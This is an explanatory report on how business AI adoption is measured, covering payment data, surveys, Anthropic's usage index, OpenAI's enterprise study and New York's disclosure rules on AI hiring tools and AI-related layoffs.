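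Payment data can capture AI use that a survey respondent doesn't know about. If an engineer buys a coding assistant with a company card, the purchase counts even if the finance manager who fills in the survey has never heard of the product. Payment data also don't depend on what the respondent thinks "AI" means. But they include unused subscriptions, and on a literal reading of Ramp's definition, a firm that pays for a whole year in January would count as an adopter in January but not in February.

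Surveys can count AI use that doesn't show up as an AI purchase by the firm. Ramp acknowledges that its index misses free tools and employees' use of personal accounts for work. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) adds AI features built into other software to this list. Benaich notes that the index can also miss purchases a firm makes outside Ramp.

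Bundled AI features could distort the trend as well as the level. According to Ramp's *Business Spending Report Summer 2026* (2026), 14% of traditional software vendors had billed for an AI feature in the past year, up from 8% a year earlier. Many had first included these features in existing subscriptions at no extra charge. A firm that used one free in 2025 and paid for it in 2026 could look like a new adopter even if its use of AI hadn't changed. A firm that drops a paid chatbot because its office software now includes one can look as if it has stopped using AI. The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders* reported that Ramp's rate fell slightly, from 42.5% in May to 42% in June, while more companies were cancelling chatbot subscriptions. Spending on models through APIs was still growing.

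The most serious objection to Ramp's estimate is that firms which choose a technology-minded payments company are more likely to buy AI anyway, which Ramp (2025) called "a fair criticism". A different mix of firm sizes can't explain Ramp's higher rate. In September 2026, half of Ramp's customers with fewer than 25 employees paid for AI, while the Census Bureau's rates that autumn were between 21% and 24% in every size class below 50 employees. Among Ramp's customers with 100 or more employees, the rate was 65.7%, compared with 33.5% and 40.7% in the Bureau's two largest classes. Either Ramp's customers are unusual for firms of their size, or many firms that pay for AI don't report it to the Census Bureau, or both.

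Ramp favours the second explanation in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, which attributes the Bureau's low figures to its old question about producing goods and services. The rate did jump when the Bureau broadened the question, but it was still less than half of Ramp's figure at the time, 46.6%. Some evidence also suggests that Ramp's customers differ from other firms. About 80% of its customers with venture capital funding pay for AI, and such start-ups are a tiny part of the American economy.

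Readers can easily forget this limit. Ramp labels its charts as showing the share of "U.S. businesses". The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which now carries the index in its public database, wrote that more than half of "all businesses" had paid for AI, although the index supports that statement only for Ramp's customers.

### McKinsey's nearly nine in ten

McKinsey surveyed individuals about their organisations, and 36% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, which are a tiny fraction of all firms. McKinsey weighted respondents by their country's share of world GDP, which corrects for having too many respondents from one country but not for having too many from large companies. It also counted a multinational as using AI even if only one department used it regularly.

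McKinsey's definition of adoption has changed. In 2017 an organisation had to use AI in a core part of its business or at scale. From 2020 it only needed to have adopted AI in one function, and since 2025 McKinsey has asked about regular use. The annual results therefore don't all measure the same thing. The last two results, 88% and 89%, are comparable but leave little room for further growth. Other questions now show changes more clearly. Among organisations using AI, the share that had begun to scale it across the whole enterprise rose from 38% to 44% in a year.

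### How little many adopters use

The executives who reported high adoption in *Firm Data on AI* did not use much AI themselves. Asked about a typical working week, 28% said they did not use it at all, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for more than five. Yotzov and colleagues assigned these answers values of 0, 0.5, 3 and 7.5 hours to calculate an average:

(0.28 × 0) + (0.41 × 0.5) + (0.24 × 3) + (0.07 × 7.5) = 1.45 hours

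The reported average is about 1.5 hours a week, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week. The calculation uses assumed values, but the result does not depend heavily on them. If the heaviest users averaged 15 hours instead of 7.5, the overall average would still be only about two hours. American employees reported 1.8 hours a week with generative AI, so executives do not seem to be especially light users. About nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

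Intensity of use can grow much faster than adoption. In the British panel, executives' average use rose by about half in less than a year, from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week, while the share of firms using AI rose by about a sixth, from 61% to 71%.

Spending is even more uneven than time. Among Ramp's customers that paid for AI in September 2026, the median firm spent $15.70 per employee per month, while the median firm in the top 1% spent $9,567.53, about 600 times as much. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Large firms are more likely to pay for AI, but they spend less per employee. In July 2026, the median was $3.39 at firms with 100 or more employees and $22.79 at those with fewer than 25.

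Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* says the company is shifting its attention to spending because the share of businesses using AI is "rapidly approaching 100%". Ramp's own index doesn't support that, since it rose only from 55.7% in July to 56.8% in October. The huge range of spending is a better reason for the shift.

Hours are also an imperfect measure of how intensively AI is used. An executive who spends five minutes giving instructions to an agent that then works all afternoon may report only the five minutes, even though the developer that runs the model has a record of the whole afternoon's work.

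## What developers' usage reports show about business customers

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of usage reports on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. It gives much finer detail than a survey of businesses can about the work that people and firms send to Claude. But it can't show how many firms use AI, and it leaves out a large part of the business use of Claude.

Outsiders had little of this information before 2025. In *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington, recommended that AI companies' transparency reports cover how people use their products, and that companies test larger data-sharing programmes with researchers. Anthropic (2025) wrote that it had also known little about how people used its models, partly because it wanted to protect their privacy. It built a tool, first called Clio and now Anthropic Insights,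 that analyses conversations without any employee reading them.

The first edition of the Index, in February 2025, drew on about a million conversations from one week and kept only those about work. Anthropic planned a follow-up every six months, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), but it has published more often, with six editions by the end of June 2026. In mid-November the Index's web page, where Anthropic posts new data, still listed 26 June as its last update. API customers first appeared in the third edition, in September 2025.

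### How a request becomes a statistic

For the January 2026 edition of its usage report, Anthropic (2026) randomly sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service, and a million records from its API, all from one week in November 2025. Each API record is a single request and Claude's response, rather than a whole conversation, because nothing in the data links one request to the next.

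Claude then classifies every record by answering a fixed set of questions about it. Suppose an insurer's software sends Claude a customer's email to label as a claim, a complaint or a general enquiry. One question is which task on a long list the request most resembles. The list comes from O*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks. Sorting an email would probably match a clerical task, so the record would count towards "office and administrative support".

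Another question asks how the user and Claude divided the work. Anthropic distinguishes five patterns and groups them under two headings:

- Automation covers "directive" use, where the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, and "feedback loops", where the user hands over a task and gives feedback as needed.
- Augmentation covers learning about a subject, working on a task together over several rounds, and asking Claude to check the user's own work.

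The insurer's email would count as directive, and therefore as automation. Some records fit none of the five patterns.

Finally, Anthropic's software counts the labels and discards small groups. In the chat data for September 2025, Anthropic published a figure for a country, or for a task within a country, only if it was based on at least 15 conversations and 5 accounts. Claude also groups similar requests without using the O*NET list, and those groups needed at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts. Outsiders can therefore see what share of API records involved sorting emails, but they learn nothing about the insurer.

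The method depends on Claude labelling records correctly, and Anthropic has tested this less well for businesses than for consumers. When it added new questions in January 2026, it checked Claude's answers about chats against a human researcher's, using a small set of conversations that users had submitted as feedback. For the API, it used internal and synthetic data instead. Anthropic says that neither set fully represents real traffic and that it is confident only in the general direction of the results. One new question was whether Claude had completed the task successfully. Claude answered yes for 67% of chats and 49% of API records, but it was judging its own work, and for the API it saw only one exchange.

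The occupational labels also describe the task, not the person. In the June 2026 edition, managers made up 23% of the Claude users who answered a survey, while management tasks made up 4% of sessions. Most managers were evidently using Claude for something other than managing. Similarly, a request to fix software may come from a bank, a hospital or a software company.

### What successive editions found about API customers

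The September 2025 edition reported that 77% of API records showed automation and 12% augmentation, while chats split almost evenly between the two. Anthropic attributes this difference to firms typically building Claude into their own software, which sends a request and passes on the answer. Computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 44% of API records, and office and administrative tasks about 10%. Around 5% of API records involved developing or evaluating AI systems.

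That edition also examined what limits firms' use of AI. Price seemed to matter little, since a task that cost 10% more than an otherwise similar one appeared only about 3% less often. Information seemed to matter more, because the tasks with the longest answers were also those for which customers supplied the most background material. Anthropic inferred that firms whose knowledge sits in scattered files or in employees' heads may struggle to use Claude for complex work. The inference is plausible, but the data come only from firms already using the API, so they provide little evidence about why other firms were not.

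By November 2025 API use had become more concentrated.

| Edition | Period of the API records | Date published | Share of records in the ten most common tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | August 2025 | 15 September 2025 | 28% |
| January 2026 | 13–20 November 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 32% |
| March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | 24 March 2026 | 33% |

The most common task, correcting software errors, accounted for one in ten API records in November. Office and administrative tasks, such as drafting sales emails, processing invoices and scheduling meetings, had risen three percentage points to 13%. This edition came out eight weeks after its data were sampled and the next just under six weeks after, compared with less than three weeks for the Census Bureau's survey.

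In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that coding was moving from the chat service to the API, mainly because of Claude Code, an agent for programmers that had grown to a large share of the sampled API traffic. Finding and contacting potential business customers had at least doubled its share of API work in three months, as had monitoring financial markets and proposing trades.

The size of the shift in coding is harder to establish. Anthropic reported that the share of chats involving computer and mathematical tasks had fallen 18% since August 2025, but its own editions put that share at 36% in August and 35% in February, a fall of about 3%. The January edition puts the same tasks at 46% of API use in one chapter and 52% in another. Differences in how Anthropic processed the records may explain both discrepancies. Either way, a change of a few points between editions is weak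 evidence that customers changed what they do.

The 77% figure is also out of date. Anthropic said in March that automation had "decreased sharply" in the API data and that augmentation had risen slightly. If so, the share of records that fit neither category, 11% in August, must have grown. Claude Code may be the cause, since it breaks a programming job into many small requests, and a request from the middle of a job can be hard to classify on its own. The drop in automation could therefore reflect a change in the sample's contents more than firms taking back work they had delegated.

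For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling, which let it track use by the hour. On the chat service and Cowork, an agent for office work, personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Personal use of the API followed a similar weekly pattern but started from a lower share. Anthropic now reports its API data by month, so outsiders can follow business use over time instead of comparing single weeks.

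The same edition introduced a survey, which Anthropic linked to respondents' use of Claude. After Anthropic excluded people with fewer than five sessions, about 9,700 respondents remained. Of these, 86% said AI had made them faster at their work, and over a third expected that within a year it could do most or nearly all of their tasks. Only 12% were women, and about 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 4% of American workers. The linked sessions came from the chat service, Cowork and Claude Code, so the survey shows how individual users see their jobs but reveals very little about firms that have built Claude into their software.

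### Why a share of records is not a share of firms or of work

Suppose ten firms use Claude through the API on a given day. One, a software company, gives an agent a programming job that would take a person twelve hours, and the agent splits it into 91 requests. The other nine firms each send one request to summarise a set of contracts, a job that would take a person four hours.

| Measure | Programming | Contracts | Programming's share |
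|---|---|---|---|
| API records | 91 | 9 | 91% |
| Firms | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Hours of human work | 12 | 36 | 25% |

The Index would report the 91%. If the software company switched to an agent that did the same job in 20 requests, programming's share would fall to 69%, even though no firm had changed what it used AI for.

Real data show the same kind of difference. In the Census Bureau's supplement, 52% of firms that used AI reported using it for sales and marketing, the most common use. In the Index's API data for August 2025, the category covering marketing and other professional writing made up 4.7% of records. The two results are compatible because many firms can each use AI a little for marketing while fewer firms send very large numbers of requests about software. A reader would therefore overestimate programming by using the Index to judge what a typical firm does with AI, or underestimate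 it by using the Census Bureau's figures to judge where the computing goes.

A few large customers could also move the API percentages by themselves. Ramp's payment data show that spending on AI is extremely concentrated, and the Index doesn't report how many customers account for a given share of its records. A rise in invoice processing could mean that a thousand firms started automating their accounts or that one accounting-software company released a new feature.

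Even within the chat service, conversations vary greatly in size. Among work conversations in the June 2026 edition, building an app typically used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and an explanation used about a fifth as many. A typical app-building conversation therefore involves at least fifteen times as much text as a typical explanation, but each counts as one conversation. Anthropic has published a more direct measure of intensity for its own staff, but the Index has no equivalent for customers. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' hours outnumbered employees' hours by six to one in August 2026.

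### What the records leave out

Like any usage report, the Index doesn't cover work done with rivals' models or with models that firms run themselves. A firm that uses both Claude and a rival's model therefore appears to use AI less than it does.

The Index also leaves out much of the business use of Claude. Its API data cover only traffic that goes directly through Anthropic, but firms can also buy access from cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. A bank that adds Claude to its existing cloud contract would not appear in the data. Large, cautious organisations may be more likely to buy this way, in which case the Index would over-represent start-ups and software companies, but Anthropic has published nothing that would show whether this is so. Even for direct traffic, the September 2025 sample came from customers who accounted for only about half of the total.

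The January 2026 edition of the Index also left out some ordinary office use. Anthropic sells chat subscriptions to organisations under the names Team and Enterprise, but the edition's chat sample covered only the Free, Pro and Max plans, which are for individuals. An accountant who drafts letters in a Claude account that her employer provides would be in neither the chat sample nor the API sample. If she did the same work in a personal account, perhaps without her employer's knowledge, she could be in the chat sample, but nothing there would identify her employer.

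Anthropic calls its API records "enterprise data" because they mostly represent use by enterprises, but the customer is often not the final user. For example, a company that sells a homework app built on Claude is an API customer, but the app's users are children. Claude classified a quarter of the API records from November 2025 as not work-related. The published data don't include customers' names, industries or sizes, so outsiders can't separate firms that use Claude for their own work from firms that resell it inside a product. They also can't calculate an adoption rate for any industry.

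The records end when Claude delivers its answer, so they don't show what customers do with it. Two translation agencies could send identical requests, and one might publish the results unread while the other has an editor rewrite every line. Both would appear as automation, although only the first would have automated the job. The 77% figure is therefore the share of exchanges in which someone handed over a task, which may be much higher than the share of tasks that firms complete without human work.

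Anthropic's economists tried to fill this gap by interviewing people at 58 companies that use Claude, and published the results in *Working with AI* on 23 November 2026. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI. Usage records could not have shown either finding. But the interviews can't show outsiders how common these changes are, because they covered only 58 companies, all of them Claude users, and were conducted by the company that sells Claude.

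### How OpenAI's business data compare

OpenAI's study of ChatGPT Enterprise customers, *How Organizations Use AI*, relates AI use to each firm's size and financial results, which the Index can't do because its data don't identify firms. But firms that buy ChatGPT Enterprise have already decided to give their staff AI, so the study can't represent businesses in general.

| Source | Accounts covered | Business accounts | What it counts |
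|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Index, chat data, January 2026 | Claude Free, Pro and Max | Team and Enterprise left out | Conversations |
| Economic Index, API data | Direct customers of Anthropic's API | Yes, with some personal use | Single requests and responses |
| *How Organizations Use AI* | ChatGPT Enterprise | Only these | Active users and output tokens per employee |

Nobody can combine these sources into one estimate of business use. A firm may pay for ChatGPT Enterprise and also send requests to Claude, and the published data offer no way to find the overlap. The sources also measure different things. OpenAI's figures would rise if more employees opened ChatGPT. The Index reports the share of Claude's traffic that goes to each task, so its API percentages would stay the same if every API customer doubled its use.

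### Whether outsiders can trust a seller's figures

Anthropic sells Claude and also chooses what to report about it. In September 2025, it featured the 77% figure for automation in the API prominently in a chapter on business customers. Six months later, it gave the sharp fall in that figure one sentence in the main text and a chart in the appendix, while the introduction mentioned only that augmentation had increased slightly. Anthropic may have given the fall little space because it thought Claude Code had caused it, but a reader who remembered the 77% figure could easily have missed the change.

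Anthropic's defence is that it releases the data and documents the method. Each of the first five editions came with a public dataset, and Anthropic (2025) lets anyone reuse the data and code under open licences. It has also published the wording of the questions it puts to Claude. Outside economists have used its distinction between automation and augmentation to study changes in employment. Some of what it publishes is unflattering, such as Claude's 49% success rate on API tasks. When Anthropic took success rates into account, its estimate of how much AI could add to annual US productivity growth fell from 1.8 to 1.0 percentage points on the API data.

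Other sellers' data offer a further check. Microsoft also found that people in poorer countries use AI relatively more for schoolwork, according to Anthropic's January edition. Because the two companies have different customers, this shared pattern is less likely to come from one company's choices, but it concerns students and private users, not firms.

The released datasets contain counts but not the conversations themselves. Outsiders can use them to recalculate percentages, find disagreements between editions, or combine the figures with employment statistics. They can't check whether Claude labelled requests correctly, draw a different sample, or investigate questions that Anthropic didn't ask. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges this last limit, writing that developers' analyses often answer "the lab's questions" rather than those of outside researchers.

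In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and METR, design their own studies. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that might help people break its rules. The groups were free to publish findings Anthropic disliked. In each study, Anthropic altered or removed categories covering less than 5% of conversations and told the researchers why. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

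The pilot also showed that the labelling can easily go wrong. The researchers never saw the conversations, so they first tested their questions on a public collection of chats. Some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories when Claude applied them to the actual conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford study because it suspected that poor wording had caused misleading results. The appendix also warns that Claude will find a problem in every conversation unless the question allows it to answer that there is none. The Index relies on the same kind of labelling, and the Imperial team tested the data's privacy protection but not the accuracy of the labels.

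These measures make it unlikely that Anthropic could invent results or hide an arithmetical mistake for long, and they are a good answer to doubts about its consumer figures. They are much less reassuring about its figures on firms, because the pilot used no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers, so no outside group in the pilot used business records to investigate its own questions. Anthropic's caution is understandable, since a category of requests could reveal a company's unannounced product.

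In October 2026 Anthropic introduced reports that show an organisation with an Enterprise subscription what work its staff are doing with Claude and where (Anthropic, *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise*, 2026). Managers can use them to examine the office use that the Index's chat sample left out, and the firm can keep the findings private.

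## Rules that require employers to disclose their use of AI

Two disclosure rules in New York have produced very little information. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a rule requiring employers to publish audits of the automated tools they use to screen job applicants. Researchers who searched for these audits found them at 18 of 391 employers. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers whether automation contributed to a mass layoff. In the first year, none of more than 160 employers answered yes.

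### What New York City requires employers to publish

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers employers that screen applicants for a job or employees for promotion with an "automated employment decision tool," such as software that scores résumés so that a recruiter reads only the best. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website before using the tool. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using it.

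The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. Its main result is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. In one of the city's examples, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women:

- Men: 667 / 1,390 = 48.0%
- Women: 555 / 1,181 = 47.0%
- Impact ratio for women: 47.0 / 48.0 = 0.979

The summary must include these figures, the source of the data and the date the employer began using the tool. Outsiders can therefore learn that a particular company uses such a tool, when it started and what the results were for each group. No survey or usage report gives that much detail about a named firm. But the city keeps no central collection of audits, so anyone who wants a list of employers that use these tools has to search employers' websites one by one.

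### Who decides whether the law applies

The city's final rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two firms buy the same résumé-scoring software. One gives the score a weight of 40%, and the interview and work experience 30% each, so it must publish an audit. The other gives the score and the interview 50% each. It doesn't have to publish one because the score doesn't outweigh the interview, even though the score counts for more than at the first firm.

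Each employer applies this test itself, and applicants can't see the weights it uses. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* quotes a lawyer whose clients put their audits aside after the final rules set the test, because they believed people were involved enough in their decisions. The law also doesn't cover software that searches a résumé database for people to invite to apply, since those people haven't yet applied for a specific job.

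### What the search of employers' websites found

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for the audits and notices, and *Null Compliance* (2024) reports the results. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a determined applicant might.

| Employers searched | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
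|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. It also included employers from a list that the researchers built partly from companies they already knew had posted audits, which may have raised the share with posted audits. However, the students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers emailed to applicants. The low count is consistent with *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), which reports a total of nineteen audits published in the law's first six months.

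When the researchers emailed the employers, 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits that the search had missed. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. The law had changed that company's behaviour, but a visitor to its website could not have told it apart from a company that ignored the law.

The audits that employers did publish were suspiciously favourable. American regulators often treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. In a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published audits are therefore poor evidence of how fair hiring software is in general.

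### How the city checked compliance

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. It asks people who complain to name the tool and explain the suspected violation, which is difficult for an applicant whose employer never mentioned a tool.

New York State's comptroller audited the department's work for the period July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's telephone hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local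 Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, also list incomplete documentation and limited proactive enforcement among the failings.

The department accepted most of the recommendations. It agreed to train its staff, route complaints properly and, where appropriate, interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools. Demonstrations could matter most, because an inspector who only reads websites can find faults in a published audit but can't tell whether a company that published no audit should have published one.

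### New York State's question about layoffs

Federal and state laws known as WARN Acts require American employers above a certain size to give advance notice of mass layoffs. New York's applies to private businesses with at least 50 full-time employees in the state, according to *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025). Employers must file the state's form at least 90 days before the layoff. The form now has a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff, and employers that tick it must name the technology.

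Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI* reported that by February 2026 New York had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers. None listed AI as a reason. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reported in May that still none did. In December, Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) also reported none "in the year since" the change, though that phrase may refer only to the first year.

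Automation may really have caused few mass layoffs. Employers gave other reasons on the form, such as economic conditions, lost contracts, bankruptcy and relocation. Very few firms using AI told the Census Bureau that winter that it had reduced their total employment. If each of the 162 employers had a 1% chance of having reason to tick the box and doing so, the chance of no ticks would be about one in five (0.99 to the power of 162). At 5%, it would be about one in 4,000. The absence of ticks is therefore compatible with a few employers in every thousand truthfully reporting automation, but not with automation being a common and openly reported cause.

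Employers are more willing to mention AI elsewhere. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts job cuts nationwide by the reasons companies give. According to Giella, it attributed 54,694 cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2025, most of which fell after New York added its question. The figure for the same months of 2026 was 142,393, or 21% of all cuts. A few very large companies could account for much of these totals, so the totals don't show how many employers should have ticked the box. They also rely on companies' stated reasons, and a company may prefer to attribute to AI cuts it would have made anyway. But they make it harder to believe that no employer in New York had anything to report.

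The form's design may explain part of the difference. The form doesn't define "technological innovation or automation", a broad phrase that should cover warehouse robots as well as chatbots. National Law Review notes that employers may also wonder whether the box is optional, since the legislature never changed the underlying law, and whether it applies when automation was only one of several causes. The form also misses gradual change. A company that stops replacing departing clerks because software now does their work has no mass layoff to report. Anthropic's interviews with business customers pointed to the same pattern.

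Some employers may not want to disclose that AI contributed to their layoffs. In an interview excerpted in Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025), the head of a company that makes layoff software described "real reputational risk" in blaming AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) had identified this reluctance as an obstacle when New York's governor announced the plan for a disclosure rule. Fortune's *How many workers laid off because of AI* (2024) gives an example from before the rule. The chief executive of UPS said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make the company's largest layoffs possible, and a spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers.

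Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley all filed layoff notices without choosing automation as a reason, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). All three have talked about adopting AI, but a company can adopt AI and lay people off for unrelated reasons, so their answers weren't necessarily false. The available evidence doesn't show whether employers were reluctant to report automation or confused by the form, though either is more plausible than automation having caused no layoffs at all.

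### What silence can mean

An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't call that a violation without knowing whether the law applied to the employer. *Null Compliance*, which takes its title from the researchers' term for this problem, lists seven possible explanations for a missing audit, some legal and some not. The employer may use no such tool, not know about the law, have decided that its tool isn't covered, still be looking for an auditor, be withholding a bad result, have notified applicants privately, or have posted the documents where nobody can find them.

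Outsiders can't calculate the compliance rate because they know how many employers published an audit but not how many the law covers. Of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, 14 had published one. Compliance was 100% if the law covered only those 14, and about 10% if it covered half of the 267. The search results would be the same in either case, so they also can't be used to estimate how many employers use hiring software.

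The layoff form avoids part of this problem, because the state knows which employers filed a notice and left the box empty. But an employer may leave it empty because the answer is no, because it doesn't know, because it thought the question was optional or because it would rather not say. The Census Bureau does count "do not know" as a separate answer.

### The European approach

Whether a tool is covered by the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, depends more on its supplier. The Act classifies software as high-risk if the supplier built it for recruiting, promoting, dismissing or monitoring workers. The two New York firms with the same résumé software would therefore normally have the same duties under the Act, however much weight each gave to the score.

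An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work, and must tell job applicants when such a system helps make decisions about them. It must also assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

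These duties inform the people affected, not the general public. The Act also sets up a public register where suppliers list their systems, but public bodies are the only users that have to register. A journalist could look up which hiring tools are on sale in Europe but not which private companies use them. New York City's law requires more disclosure about which companies use such tools.

The EU AI Act's register partly addresses the problem of undisclosed exemptions. Suppliers can claim that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they must document that claim and enter it in the register, so outsiders can see and dispute it. Under New York City's law, an employer that decides it is exempt doesn't have to tell anyone.

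The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

### Newer American laws and the federal bill

Several American states have gone further than New York's tick box or are trying to.

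| Measure | What employers must report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 951 | Whether AI or other automation caused a mass layoff, relocation or closure | Signed 30 September 2026; takes effect July 2027 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Use of AI in hiring; whether layoffs are connected to AI or other technology | In effect since October 2026 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Annual report on AI use and its effects on staff | Passed June 2026; unsigned in early September |
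| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs | In Congress; not enacted |

California's law requires employers to make an extra disclosure when AI caused a layoff, and the state's employment department must publish a summary every quarter. Employers will be the first to judge whether AI was the cause. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* points out that the size thresholds and penalties stay the same, so the law will still miss gradual job losses.

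The New York bill would reveal much more, because it isn't tied to layoffs. It would apply to listed companies and, as Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) reported, to businesses with more than 50 employees. According to 林's summary for Taiwanese businesses, *紐約州兩項AI法案將生效 企業恐面臨生成式AI與勞工報告新規* (2026), each employer would report by 1 March every year on layoffs, reduced hours, new hires and unfilled posts due to AI. It would also have to disclose what it uses AI for, how often and for how long. These reports would be a rare official source on how intensively employers use AI, although the public would see only combined figures. Employers that failed to report would have 90 days to correct the problem, and could then be fined up to $500 a day.

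In August, the sponsors of New York's AI Labor Information Act urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reports that the bill was still awaiting her signature on 4 September. Giella's December article on state laws doesn't mention it.

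At the federal level, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Mark Warner introduced the U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) on 5 November 2025, and the Senate sent it to committee. It would make major companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). Three House members introduced a version in June 2026. Giella still described the act as a proposal on 3 December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* reviews the act and five other bills on AI and jobs from the year to March 2026.

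### Employers' objections and proposed repairs

Employers' lawyers complained about the layoff question before it took effect. Mondaq's *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements* said it added a duty to an already complex notice, with no guidance on how to present the information or what the state would do with it. Although employers only have to tick a box, the right answer may be hard to work out. If a company dismisses 300 people after sales fall, and new software helps the remaining staff cover their work, its managers could honestly disagree about whether automation contributed to the layoffs.

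Legal definitions of the tools covered can be too broad or too narrow. In the City of New York's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, a consultant who works on hiring tests warned that the city's hiring law might cover "virtually any test". The city revised its definition after hearing from employers, software companies and campaigners. The final definition spares employers from auditing every minor tool, but it also makes it easy for them to conclude that they are exempt.

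Employers also have a legal reason to stay silent. A published impact ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, and the city's law doesn't protect companies that publish one. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If a company thinks it has a 1% chance of being caught, its expected fine is less than $5,500 a year, which may seem small compared with the cost of a lawsuit. This legal risk seems a stronger objection than the paperwork, because it gives the companies with the worst results the most reason to hide them.

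The researchers mainly propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. They would also require employers to submit audits in a standard format to one public collection. These changes would remove most of the room for interpretation, but more employers would have to pay for audits, including some whose software has little influence on hiring. The researchers also suggest setting a minimum acceptable impact ratio and making employers report how applicants fare without the tool, since human recruiters may be more biased than the software.

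Heavier penalties are another option. A separate New York proposal, the "automation displacement protection act", would require notice when AI or other automation eliminates jobs or cuts total working hours by at least 25% within a year. Employers would have to describe the tasks and name the supplier, and wilful violations could cost up to $10,000 a day. But if the chance of detection is 1%, even the maximum fine has an expected cost of only $100 a day. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer Giella interviewed, would instead reward employers that commission independent bias audits and fix what they find. This would address employers' fear that honesty will be used against them.

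A simpler change would be to require every employer above a certain size to state each year whether it uses hiring software and, if it claims an exemption, why. Inspectors could then check a sample of the employers that answered no. A false statement would be easier to punish than a missing web page, and researchers would know how many employers the law covers.

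## How internal use at Anthropic and OpenAI came to light

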